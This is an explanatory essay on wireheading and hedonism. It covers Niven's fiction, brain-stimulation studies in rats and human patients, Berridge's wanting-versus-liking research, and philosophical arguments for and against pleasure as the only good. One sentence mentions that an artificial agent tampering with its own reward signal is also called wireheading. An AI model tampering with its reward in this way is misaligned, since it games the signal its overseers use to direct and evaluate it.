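# Wireheading and the Maximisation of Pleasure as Ethical Goals

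## What are wireheading and hedonism?

Wireheading means producing pleasure by acting directly on the system that generates it, without the activities and events that normally cause it. A wireheader, a being that lives this way, would get the pleasure of a good meal without eating, from an electric current or from a brain or program designed to produce it. Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure is good, and only pain bad, for the one who has it. If that view is right, the source of a pleasure makes no difference to its worth, and a wireheader with enough pleasure has an excellent life. Filling the world with such lives may then seem an excellent use of resources.

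Many people find this repugnant, and some take it as proof that hedonism is false. Gómez-Emilsson (2016), in *Wireheading Done Right*, complained that the idea tends to end conversations and that critics use it as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a view must be wrong because something absurd follows from it. He writes for the Qualia Research Institute. Qualia (singular quale) are what experiences are like for the one who has them, such as the look of red or the pain of a burn. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. Gómez-Emilsson separates valence from arousal, the intensity of a state. The thrill of expecting something great and the calm of hugging a loved one both have high valence, but only the thrill has high arousal. So bliss can be calm, and "pleasure" below covers any experience that feels good.

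The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction. In 1969 Larry Niven published a detective story, first as *The Organleggers* and later as *Death by Ecstasy*. In its opening pages, which AbeBooks reprints, a police investigator of the 2120s finds an old friend dead, with a cylinder protruding from the top of his head and a cord running from it to a wall socket. The cylinder is a "droud", a transformer for people addicted to current in the pleasure centre of the brain. Niven had in mind real experiments of the 1950s, in which rats repeatedly pressed a lever to receive a pulse of current to the brain.

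The idea of wireheading dates to 1969 in Niven's fiction, but the word may have appeared a few years later. A reader on the Straight Dope message board, in the thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, browsed the 1969 story and found only "current addiction"; he found "wirehead" in another Niven story, *The Defenseless Dead*, from 1973. He only browsed the earlier story, so he may have missed the word there. Niven's scene ties constant pleasure to solitude, self-neglect and death, none of which is part of the definition of wireheading.

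### Three proposals under one name

Niven's dead miner is an example of the oldest proposal, which is to put an electrode in the brain of an existing person. The electrode adds a source of pleasure but leaves the rest of the mind unchanged. The user still has memories, friends, plans and perhaps children, and will neglect all of these if the current is absorbing enough. People dislike this proposal in large part because the user abandons a life already under way.

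The British philosopher David Pearce proposes instead to use genetic engineering to give people a permanently high mood. Mood tends to return to a typical level, the hedonic set-point, after good and bad events, and Pearce wants to raise that level greatly. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, an essay on his website HedWeb, he presents this as an alternative to wireheading and calls the image of electrically triggered bliss a misconception of what is being offered. *David Pearce*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, describes his aim as "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss" and contrasts it with indiscriminate, maxed-out bliss.

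Some invented numbers illustrate the contrast. Suppose that a person's mood today moves between −5 and +5, where zero is neutral. Under Pearce's scheme it might move between +5 and +15. Touching a hot stove would drop her from +12 to +6, which would still feel good but enough worse to give her a strong reason to pull her hand away. Someone fixed at +15 whatever happened would have no such signal. People under Pearce's scheme could also go on preferring one book, friend or job to another, because their moods would still vary.

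Whether raising the set-point counts as wireheading depends on the definition. It does on Gómez-Emilsson's usage, since he counts as wireheads all beings who have changed their reward architecture so as to be happy all the time. On the definition above, it partly does, because the raised baseline comes from direct action on the system rather than from anything the person does, while the ups and downs still have ordinary causes. The objection that wireheaders lose touch with the world therefore applies much more strongly to the electrode than to the raised set-point.

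In the most radical version, somebody creates new minds instead of altering an existing patient. These minds, perhaps digital, do nothing except feel bliss. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how much of its potential value the future might miss, imagines a future full of such "happiness machines", which lack meaningful autonomy or growth. The example assumes that a machine could have feelings. A happiness machine has no earlier life, plans or friends to lose, so objections based on what the electrode takes from its user do not apply. A critic has to argue instead that the machine's existence is worth little, or that its makers should have made something else.

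Computer scientists also say an artificial agent is wireheading when it tampers with its own reward signal, but whether pleasure produced in this way is good is a separate question.

### From pleasure to the sum of pleasure

The argument for wireheading starts from the distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to other things, as wealth is, and intrinsic value if it is good in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) describes well-being as what is intrinsically good *for someone*.

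A theory of well-being covers only what makes a life go well for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally admirable and good for the people who receive it, but whether giving was good for the donor is a separate question.

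Hedonism is one such theory. It differs from psychological hedonism, the claim that people in fact always pursue their own pleasure, and has little to do with the everyday "hedonist" who lives for parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia separates two claims within it. Substantive hedonism is the claim that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, and explanatory hedonism is the claim that pleasure is good because it is pleasant. Somebody could accept the first and reject the second, holding for instance that pleasure is good because it fulfils human nature. They could then doubt that wireheading is good for us, on the grounds that a current through the brain doesn't fulfil our nature. An explanatory hedonist can't raise this objection, because on their view pleasantness alone makes pleasure good.

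Hedonists disagree about how to measure the value of a pleasure. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, measured it chiefly by duration and intensity, and his version gives the most straightforward case for wireheading. John Stuart Mill added quality, holding that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare is by its nature worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Mill might therefore rank the wireheader's bliss very low. The standard objection to Mill is that quality must then be something beyond pleasantness, so pleasantness is no longer the only thing that makes pleasure good.

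Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure is. Eating hamburgers, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo do not obviously have a feeling in common, so some philosophers say that a pleasure is any experience its subject wants to continue. On that account, a device would have to supply some experience and the wish for more of it, rather than pleasure by itself.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories. This became the usual division, though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues against it. According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. If she wants to write a great novel, merely having the experience of writing one does not satisfy that desire. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship,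 are good for people beyond any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. Pleasure may also be on the list, but a life with only pleasure would lack the other goods.

In ordinary life the choice among these theories rarely matters because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, money, education and health make people better off on any of them. They expect the theories to disagree sharply for a civilisation able to design minds at will. If an objective-list theory is true, a future of happiness machines loses almost everything of value. If hedonism is true, a future of human lives full of striving and friendship could be a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported happiness machines. On desire theories, the answer depends on what each mind wants. An electrode user who still wants to finish her novel does badly, while a mind designed to want only bliss does well if it is given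 bliss.

Hedonism about well-being concerns only what is good for a given individual, so it does not by itself oblige anyone to build such minds. Two further steps lead from it to total hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of pleasure minus pain, whoever has it.

The first is welfarism, the claim that well-being is the only thing of value. It is appealing because it is hard to see why something that benefits nobody should count as good. But a hedonist about well-being can reject welfarism by saying that pleasure is all that is good for people and that a beautiful landscape is also good, though not for anyone. G. E. Moore thought there was no real difference between "good for" and "good". He argued in 1903 that when I call a pleasure good for me, I can mean only that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. If Moore was right,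 hedonism about well-being is already a claim about the value of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry rejects his argument as circular because the argument assumes that "good" is the only evaluative notion we need.

The second step is to add. On what population ethicists call the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. Combined with hedonism and welfarism, this gives

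$$V=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\int_{b_i}^{d_i}\bigl(p_i(t)-q_i(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $N$ is the number of minds that ever exist, $b_i$ and $d_i$ are the moments at which mind $i$ begins and ends, and $p_i(t)$ and $q_i(t)$ are the intensities of its pleasure and pain at time $t$. The integral adds up one mind's pleasure minus its pain over its whole life, and the sum adds the results over all minds. $V$ does not depend on where a pleasure came from, or on whether the mind having it resembles any other. $N$ can vary, so creating a new happy mind raises $V$, as does making an existing one happier.

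The formula relies on the strong assumption that the feelings of different minds can be compared on a single scale. Pleasure and pain are hard to measure from outside, which is one reason economists turned to the preferences people reveal in their choices.

Adding up pleasure over time is controversial even within one life. In one thought experiment, a soul in heaven chooses between eighty years as a fulfilled human and a life of any length as a barely sentient oyster with a faint, steady pleasure. If the human has 10 units of net pleasure a year and the oyster has 0.01, the human life totals 800 units, and the oyster's total exceeds that after 80,000 years. Some people accept that the oyster life would then be better. Many say they would choose the human life however long the oyster lived, so they reject total pleasure as the measure of how good a life is.

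Adding well-being across minds raises separate doubts. Egalitarians may give extra weight to the worse off. Others set a positive critical level and count each life by how far its well-being is above or below that level. On the total view, a thousand lives worth 2 units each are better than ten lives worth 100 each, by 2,000 to 1,000. With a critical level of 5, the thousand lives score −3,000 and the ten score 950. This matters for artificial bliss because a mind that exists for a minute may be ecstatic throughout and still have a small lifetime total. If that total is below the critical level, each such mind makes the outcome worse, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future made up entirely of brief, happy lives could then be worse than nothing.

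These claims rank outcomes. Act-utilitarians add a claim about right action, which is that everyone ought to bring about the top-ranked outcome. This is demanding, since a utilitarian who took it seriously might have little joy in their own life because they spent it working for the pleasure of others.

### What people recoil from

People who feel disgust at wireheading may be reacting to the idea of becoming wireheaders themselves. Pearce, on HedWeb, describes "our revulsion at the prospect of turning ourselves into undignified wirehead rats". Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives a person any experiences she wants while she floats in a tank, also concerns a choice for oneself. Refusing is some evidence against hedonism about well-being if the person refuses for her own sake. A mother who turns down the electrode because her children need her gives no evidence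 against hedonism, since their pleasure and pain count too.

Pearce expects most people to recoil from worldwide wireheading too, but a whole world of wireheaders raises new considerations. Somebody has to grow the food and keep the electricity on. Even if machines do that reliably, a critic can grant that each inhabitant is as well off as anyone could be and still think the world a poor one, because nobody in it discovers or makes anything. She would then be rejecting welfarism but not hedonism about well-being. She might not object to a world of people with Pearce's raised set-point, who go on working and falling in love.

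The last candidate is the conversion of the whole universe into hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to yield the most pleasure per unit of resources, which Pearce calls utilitronium. Pearce is a negative utilitarian, who puts the relief of suffering first. Elsewhere on HedWeb he objects that classical utilitarianism would oblige a future superintelligence to obliterate even a blissful civilisation in a "utilitronium shockwave", because its matter could hold more pleasure in another arrangement. This problem comes from adding up pleasure and having a duty to maximise the total, whatever one thinks of an electrode for oneself. Someone might accept the wire but oppose the shockwave, or refuse the wire but see no harm in a few happiness machines on a dead planet. A right not to be killed, if people have one, would forbid the shockwave wherever anybody lives, but it would not settle what to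 do with an empty galaxy.

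## What does direct stimulation of the reward system do?

James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of the rats that inspired Niven's droud at McGill University in Montreal. In 1953 Olds noticed that one rat kept returning to the part of an open enclosure where it had received a pulse of current. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* reports that the experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat trigger the current itself, and that the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. Nobody definitively checked where the tip of that first electrode lay, but X-ray images suggested that it was in or near the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain.

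In the experiments that followed, a rat typically pressed a lever to receive a short train of electrical pulses. How often it pressed depended heavily on where the electrode was. Rats with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in eating and drinking, pressed several thousand times an hour for days. Olds also ran a 48-hour test to see whether the rats would become sated. Those with hypothalamic electrodes kept pressing until they were exhausted, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon, the large front part of the brain, slowed sharply after four to eight hours.

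Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and they tolerated stronger shocks for brain stimulation than for food. Olds reported in 1956 that hungry rats often stimulated themselves instead of eating available food. In some later experiments, rats could get food and stimulation only during the same limited period each day, so time at the lever left less time for eating. These rats went without food to the point of starvation. They strongly preferred stimulation when they had to choose, but they might have stopped to eat if food had been available all day.

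Olds called the sites "pleasure centers in the brain", a natural inference because the animals worked so hard for the stimulation that they seemed to enjoy it. Some of the rats' behaviour doesn't fit this interpretation well. Animals that work to start the current will often work to stop it too, and a rat that has given up pressing may start again after a single free pulse. Olds himself came to have doubts. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) point out in *Pleasure systems in the brain* that in his last publication, in 1977, he wrote that the question of a common denominator such as pleasure was "unanswered".

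### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, thinks that most of these electrodes produced desire with little or no pleasure. He distinguishes wanting from liking, or enjoyment. By wanting he means a pull towards something, which he calls incentive salience, rather than a considered wish. A person who has firmly decided to give up a drug may still feel this pull strongly at the sight of a syringe.

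Berridge once believed that the two always went together, but experiments on rats changed his mind, as he describes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018). Rats can't report what they enjoy, so he and his colleagues watched their faces. A sweet taste makes a rat lick its lips and stick out its tongue rhythmically, and a bitter one makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies make similar faces on their first day of life.

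In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used these expressions to test whether rats with current in the lateral hypothalamus eat so much because the current makes food taste better. If it did, the rats should have shown more pleasure at a drop of sugar solution. Under stimulation they ate at least four times as much as normal, but their faces showed no more liking for sugar and, if anything, more disgust. The current made them eat more without making them enjoy the food more.

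Work on dopamine, a chemical messenger that stimulation at such sites releases, produced similar results. In 1980, Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the feeling of pleasure. When experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine neurons in a rat's reward system, the rat lost all desire to eat but licked its lips at sweet tastes as usual. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate sweet tastes as highly as healthy people do. In other studies, drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much volunteers said they wanted more cocaine, but not how much they said they liked it. Wise had withdrawn his hypothesis by the mid-1990s.

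Berridge's group found several "hedonic hotspots" in the rat brain, areas of about a cubic millimetre each where certain chemicals strengthen the response to a pleasant taste. One takes up about a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, a structure central to reward. An opioid drug injected there at least doubles a rat's liking for sugar, while dopamine increases only wanting. Injected further back in the accumbens, the opioid halves the liking but still makes the rat want to eat more. This is particularly good evidence that wanting and liking have separate circuits, because one drug moves them in opposite directions. Researchers are still finding hotspots, most recently the one reported in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*.

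The hotspots also depend on one another. Activating the one in the accumbens recruits another in the ventral pallidum, which receives many of the accumbens's signals. If experimenters block opioid signals in either, stimulating the other no longer increases liking. Wanting, by contrast, has a large and robust network, and Berridge suggests that this may be why intense desires are so much more common than intense pleasures. Anyone trying to produce pleasure with a wire would be aiming at small targets surrounded by tissue that mostly produces desire.

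In a later experiment, rats wanted an object that hurt them. *The Erotic Button*, a post on the blog A Chemical Mind, describes work by Berridge and David Nguyen with a metal rod that gave rats a shock when they touched it. Rats normally bury such an object. Nguyen and Berridge used a beam of light to activate neurons in the rats' reward circuits whenever they came within two centimetres of the rod. The rats kept returning to the rod, flinching each time, and some even chewed it. They ignored a lever that would have given them the stimulation without the shock, which suggests they were not enduring the shock for the sake of a pleasant stimulation. Once the experimenters switched off the light, the rats buried the rod.

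There is still room for doubt about whether the rats in the older experiments felt pleasure. The face test measures how much a rat likes a taste, and Berridge and Kringelbach concede that a current might feel wonderful in itself without making the rat like sugar more. A facial reaction may also occur without conscious feeling, which is what a hedonist cares about. Evidence from people matters because they can say what the stimulation felt like.

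### Robert Heath's patients

From the 1950s, the American psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in institutionalised patients with depression, schizophrenia and other conditions. He targeted what he called the septal area, which he defined broadly enough to include the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum and part of the hypothalamus. Heath reported dramatic effects. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, patients nearly catatonic with despair smiled, talked and even giggled, but their symptoms returned when the current stopped.

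Heath then let some patients stimulate themselves by pressing a button. The best known, whom Heath called B-19, was a 24-year-old man who had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression. In one three-hour session he pressed the button about 1,500 times, and he protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the current gave him feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, however, the man expressed no delight in the sensations, and Heath wondered whether he was simply bad at expressing what he felt. Strong wanting would explain the pressing and the protest whether or not he enjoyed the stimulation, so the evidence that he felt pleasure is largely Heath's word.

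Heath also abused his position. B-19 was gay, and Heath used the stimulation to try to make him attracted to women, arranging for him to have sex with a female prostitute as part of the attempt. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes him as consenting, and notes that the study became infamous in the history of "gay conversion therapy". A suicidal patient who depended on his doctor was in a poor position to refuse, and changing whom he desired was no treatment for his depression or epilepsy. Because he depended on Heath, he may also have felt some pressure to report what Heath hoped to hear, which is a reason for caution about the evidence.

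### The woman who could not put the dial down

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain. It lay in a part of the right thalamus that relays sensations from the body. Soon after the operation she found that the current also produced erotic sensations. These were strongest when she left the stimulator at 75 per cent of its maximum and added short bursts at full power. The bursts brought strong arousal but no orgasm.

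At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. The fingertip she used on the dial developed a chronic ulcer, and she tampered with the device to get more current. The bursts sometimes set off episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. During stimulation the left side of her body became weak and lost sensation. Over two years she developed frequent anxiety attacks, a sense of unreality about herself and bouts of compulsive water drinking, and she became almost completely inactive. At times she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, but each time she soon demanded it back.

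Accounts of the case differ on whether she enjoyed it. The medical report, which Mind Hacks reproduces at length, describes the response as pleasurable. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, says that it felt so good that she ignored every other discomfort. *The Erotic Button* says that she can't have felt any pleasure, and quotes her own phrase for the sensation, "pleasant discomfort". Neither extreme is convincing, because her phrase suggests some pleasure, but nothing that would explain two years of giving up everything else. Berridge, whom the blog's author asked about the case, replied, "No one would sign up for such an electrode if advertised by her description".

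Her begging also matters for the account of pleasure as any experience its subject wants to continue. She kept turning up the dial, but she also wanted somebody to take the stimulator away. Her experience counts as a great pleasure if "wants" refers to the pull that Berridge describes, but it may hardly count as one if the word refers to her considered wish. Supporters of the account have to decide which they mean before they can say whether an electrode like hers produces pleasure.

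### Ten out of ten at four volts

The best evidence that electrical brain stimulation can make someone feel extremely good comes from a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. He was already being treated with deep brain stimulation through electrodes in his nucleus accumbens. When he came to a hospital in Tübingen to have the battery changed, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each. "How Happy Is Too Happy?" (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes the case, and Nautilus retells it.

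At 1 volt the man rated his happiness at about 2 and his anxiety at 8. At 2 volts they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he broke into a huge smile and said it was like being high on drugs. At 5 volts he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much". The ecstasy was almost out of control, and his anxiety rose to 7. He and Synofzik settled on 3 volts, which left both at a more or less normal level.

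The next day he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, telling him that a permanent state of rapture might be unhealthy and that good events should be able to feel good. The patient gave in but later stopped coming to his check-ups. In their paper, the three doctors objected that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness in this way was beneficial, and that the equipment and surgery cost tens of thousands of dollars. They did not call it wrong in itself.

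A critic of "pleasure electrodes" could reply that the man mistook desire for enjoyment. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that this happens to some extent with cocaine, because a surge of wanting makes everything seem more attractive, which can feel like euphoria. They also allow that cocaine may release the brain's own opioids and so produce real liking, and a current might do the same. The question may not matter much to a hedonist, because if the man's state at 4 volts felt good to him, it was a pleasure, whatever circuit produced it.

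Other patients' reactions look more like pure wanting. Berridge describes a woman who talked without stopping when doctors first switched on an electrode in her subthalamic nucleus. Under further stimulation she tried to embrace and kiss people and, according to the published case report, was in love with two neurologists. A man with an electrode in his accumbens remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its famous cathedral and intended to go. He went the day after his operation. The stimulation apparently gave both patients an urge to do something, which then became focused on whatever was nearby, and neither seems to have been overwhelmed by pleasure.

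The most notorious cases are therefore a poor test of hedonism. People who picture wireheading as a rat starving at its lever, or a woman with an ulcerated finger, are recoiling from compulsion, self-neglect and the loss of control, and a hedonist can recoil from these too. If the woman's stimulation gave her a little pleasure and a great deal of anxiety, and her family also suffered, then it was bad by hedonist standards. If wireheading means producing *pleasure*, some of the famous rats may not have been wireheaders. Synofzik's patient is much closer to a fair test, and it is hard to find his few minutes of stimulation at 4 volts repugnant.

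### How long does it last?

On the hedonist's view, a wireheader's life would be excellent only if the pleasure lasted. It might fade through tolerance, where the same dose has less effect after repeated use, or through habituation, where the response to an unchanging stimulus weakens. Both concern the strength of a feeling, which is a separate matter from whether repeated pleasures are worth less.

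Rats that press for 48 hours without slowing don't show that brain stimulation escapes both, because pressing measures wanting, and wanting can grow while liking shrinks. Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson think this is how drug addiction works. Repeated use makes the dopamine system of a susceptible person more sensitive, sometimes for years, so the drug becomes harder to resist even if it gives less and less pleasure. The same may be true of a person with a button. Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator to get a stronger current, which could mean that the sensation was fading, that her craving was growing, or both. Her pain relief did fade. According to *The Erotic Button*, an earlier electrode had helped her for six months and then stopped working, and the pain came back a few months after she received the second.

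The clearest lasting benefit has been relief for people with severe depression. The neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried stimulation for depression in 2003, in a small area of the cortex that is overactive in depressed people. During the operation their patient suddenly felt a "great, great calm", which she compared to seeing the first shoots after a long winter. The feeling disappeared as soon as they turned off the current. Patients who reacted this way often became less depressed over the following months, but the lasting effect came gradually and without euphoria. Mayberg told Frank that she brings people "from minus 10 to 0". To a hedonist that is a large gain, since relief from misery counts as much as an equal amount of added pleasure, but it does not show that stimulation can keep a person at plus 10.

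Thomas Schläpfer, a psychiatrist in Bonn and one of Synofzik's co-authors, aims to restore his patients' capacity for pleasure. He stimulates the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres. Rats press the lever especially vigorously when it stimulates this tract. Schläpfer said he had never seen even hypomania, a mild form of mania, in these patients. The worst reaction to too much current was a tingling like that from too much coffee. Stimulating this tract evidently need not make a person ecstatic, although the comparison with rats is loose because his patients were severely depressed and he was choosing settings to treat them.

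None of these patients experienced bliss that lasted at full strength. B-19's session took three hours, and Portenoy's patient continued for two years but grew anxious and inactive. The man in Tübingen came closest, with a rating of 10 out of 10, but he was at 4 volts only for a test. Synofzik refused to leave the stimulator at that setting, so the case doesn't show whether the man would still have felt that way a month later.

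## Why might wireheaded pleasure be good?

Suppose that engineers overcame these problems and could give someone strong, lasting pleasure directly. The main argument that her pleasure would be good starts from what pleasure is like, and has four steps:

1. When I attend to a pleasure of my own, I notice that it feels good, and in noticing this I learn that it is good.
2. What I notice is a quality of the feeling itself, whatever caused it.
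3. A wire, a gene or a program could produce a feeling with exactly the same quality.
4. So the pleasure it produced would be just as good in itself.

Step 3 is fairly easy to accept. A woman who wrongly believes she has won a prize feels real joy, so a feeling doesn't need its usual cause. The argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 2. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that wireheaded pleasure is good, and a hedonist also has to show that nothing other than pleasure is.

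### Goodness as something felt

The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts* (2023), defends both steps. She thinks some qualia are good or bad in themselves, and has called these normative qualia ("normative" means concerning how things ought to be). She imagines a scientist listing every quality found in human experience. The scientist can describe the colours, sounds and smells, but she can describe two other qualities only by calling one good and the other bad. Rawlette concludes that an accurate description of these feelings includes their value. She argues that if we had never felt either, we might still pursue some things and avoid others, but we would not know what it meant for something to be worth having for its own sake.

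G. E. Moore objected to any view of this kind. He argued that "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing, because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that "good" is ambiguous. We can sensibly doubt whether a pleasure is good overall, since it may lead to misery later, but she thinks we can't sensibly say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. She may be right, but this doesn't show that "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same thing. An ascetic who thought pleasure neither good nor bad in itself would be mistaken on her view, but he wouldn't seem to be misusing the word "good".

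Rawlette accepts an uncomfortable consequence of step 2, that if a torturer's pleasure feels exactly as good as the pleasure of nursing an injured bird back to health, the two are equally good in themselves. She adds that a disposition to enjoy torture is one of the worst traits a person can have, because of how it affects others. People who think that the torturer's pleasure has no value, or makes things worse, must hold that the value of a pleasure depends partly on what the person is enjoying. That would be a reason to reject step 2, but it wouldn't by itself condemn the wireheader, who takes no pleasure in anyone's suffering.

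Other philosophers doubt that any feeling is good or bad apart from our attitude to it. Christine Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible if you take a tranquilliser or lie down, although the sensations stay the same. Rawlette answers that pain normally has two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, which can occur separately. People on morphine, or with certain brain injuries, sometimes still feel the sensation but no longer mind it. Rawlette argues that they have lost a feeling and not merely a tendency to avoid harm, since the body can pull away from harm without any conscious pain.

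She also cites the doctor Paul Brand, who treated people with leprosy. The disease had destroyed the feeling in their hands and feet, so he made gloves and socks with sensors that warned them when they were damaging a finger or toe. They ignored the warnings. He then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel, and they switched it off. This is good evidence that information alone doesn't motivate people the way pain does. But Brand's patients would have behaved the same way if pain were merely something humans are strongly disposed to get rid of, so the case can't show that pain is bad in itself.

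If the argument works, it shows that my own pleasure is good. Rawlette makes three arguments that it gives other people reasons to act too. First, when I am in pain, I feel not only that I have a reason to escape, but also that anyone who can help ought to. Second, this feeling doesn't refer to any particular person who should act on it. Third, she thinks that a person is just a series of linked experiences, beliefs and desires. If so, no deep fact makes my pain tomorrow matter more to me than yours. The third argument depends on a disputed theory of personal identity. The first may show only that people in pain badly want help, which is true but doesn't oblige anyone to create new happy minds.

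### The reliability argument

Neil Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2023), tries to show that pleasure is probably the *only* good thing. His argument has three premises, which in slightly simplified form are:

- **R1.** How reliable a process is depends on how likely the beliefs it produces are to be true.
- **R2.** Phenomenal introspection, which means looking inward at what an experience is like, reliably produces the belief that pleasure is good.
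- **R3.** No other process is independently reliable at producing moral beliefs.

R1 is a definition. If a process has produced 1,000 beliefs and 954 of them are true, someone who knows nothing else about one of these beliefs should think it 95.4 per cent likely to be true.

Sinhababu supports R2 by appealing to introspection's track record outside ethics. I learn that my experience of sound has a volume by attending to what I hear, and I can safely assume that other people's does too. He argues that I likewise learn that pleasure is good by attending to it. He compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope, which had proved reliable for distant things on earth and so could be trusted when it showed moons around Jupiter.

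His case for R3 rests on moral disagreement and on evolution. Many societies have proudly committed genocide, while others consider it one of the worst crimes. Whatever process produces such contradictory beliefs must often go wrong. Evolution shaped our moral judgement to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if this also made our judgements true. The word "independently" excludes processes that need true moral beliefs to start from, such as logical reasoning, which has an excellent record but reaches true moral conclusions only from true moral premises.

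R3 is the most vulnerable of the three. How reliable a process looks depends on what we count as one process. Human eyesight is poor in fog and very good at noon, and averaging the two would be a poor guide to how well we see at noon. Moral judgement may be similar. People who approve of a massacre are often frightened or greedy, or believe lies about the victims, and someone who knows the facts and reflects calmly may do much better. Sinhababu admits that another small but reliable process might exist, but he asks for evidence of it, perhaps from true beliefs it produces outside ethics. This test is hard for any ability that deals only with moral questions, because if people could directly recognise that betraying a friend is wrong, there might be no way to check that ability outside ethics.

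The evolutionary argument also threatens R2. Evolution would obviously have favoured creatures that took their own pleasure to be good, since they would pursue food and sex more keenly. Sinhababu thinks introspection survives this argument because it has a good record on other matters. But that record supports beliefs about how pleasure *feels*, and the dispute is over whether something that feels good is good.

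*A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), by Ben Bramble, another hedonist, gives reasons to doubt whether introspection accurately reveals even our own feelings. Bramble quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely looks for anger in himself while washing the dishes and finds none, though his wife can see it in his face. He also quotes Daniel Haybron's example of a whining refrigerator, whose owner stops noticing the noise and learns only when it ends that it had been spoiling his day. Bramble thinks that all pleasures share a feeling. Fred Feldman, also a hedonist, rejects this view because the pleasures of sunbathing and of drinking a cold beer seem to him nothing like each other. Bramble replies that there may be a common feeling we fail to notice. His reply requires introspection to be weak, whereas Sinhababu needs it to be trustworthy. The two positions are compatible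 if introspection is reliable about obvious things, such as whether a burn hurts, and poor at subtle ones. It is less clear whether "pleasure is good" is one of the obvious things.

The argument has a further gap even if all three premises are true. By Sinhababu's own account, introspection produces beliefs only about experience, so it would not detect a good outside experience even if one existed. Similarly, someone who could only hear would have no evidence of colours, but she shouldn't conclude that the world probably has none. R1 to R3 imply that pleasure is the only good for which we have reliable evidence, which is much weaker than implying that it is the only good. Somebody deciding whether to fill a galaxy with happiness machines would also need to know how likely the machines are to displace something else of value.

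Sinhababu's second argument is meant to explain why every possible being with moral feelings should be pleased by pleasure. He treats hope and other feelings as representations, which are accurate when they match their objects, as a quotation is accurate if its words are the same as the original's. My hope for your happiness is pleasant, like the happiness itself, so in this way it is accurate. He concludes that pleasure is what everyone should hope for. But many accurate representations don't resemble what they represent. A thermometer reading isn't hot, and the word "loud" can be whispered. If moral feelings work more like thermometers than like quotations, they could accurately represent something other than pleasure.

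Hedonists can also appeal to simplicity. In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Joe Nelson (2020) defends an austere version of hedonism close to Bentham's and, like Bramble, holds that all pleasures share a common feeling. Nelson hopes to show that this theory is as plausible as its rivals and then use its simplicity as a tiebreaker, though he doesn't think he can establish it beyond reasonable doubt. The tiebreaker won't persuade anyone who finds the theory clearly less plausible than the alternatives.

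### How much follows from "pleasure is good"?

Most people would agree that pleasure is good in the sense that, other things being equal, there is nothing wrong with it and we often come to want it. Hedonism needs a much stronger claim, which implies that anyone who fails to value some pleasure is making a mistake, that no state without pleasure is desirable in itself, and that more pleasure is always better. Introspection may support the modest claim, but it can hardly establish how everyone should behave towards pleasure in every part of life, as the stronger claim requires.

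A woman might prefer a short, easy life to millions of happy years that she would have to work extremely hard for. She works hard for her friends and for people in need, but the prospect of so much pleasure for herself doesn't move her. The hedonist has to say that she is wrong about what is good for her. Yet she may enjoy a hot bath exactly as much as the hedonist does, so it is hard to say what she has failed to notice about how pleasure feels.

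In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two purposes of appealing to felt goodness. One is to explain how we could know objective truths about what matters, and the other is to show that these truths favour pleasure. He thinks the most defensible view in this area leaves a good deal mysterious and gives little support to hedonism in particular. Someone might be convinced that agony gives everyone a reason to stop it and still have no view on whether knowledge or friendship is also valuable.

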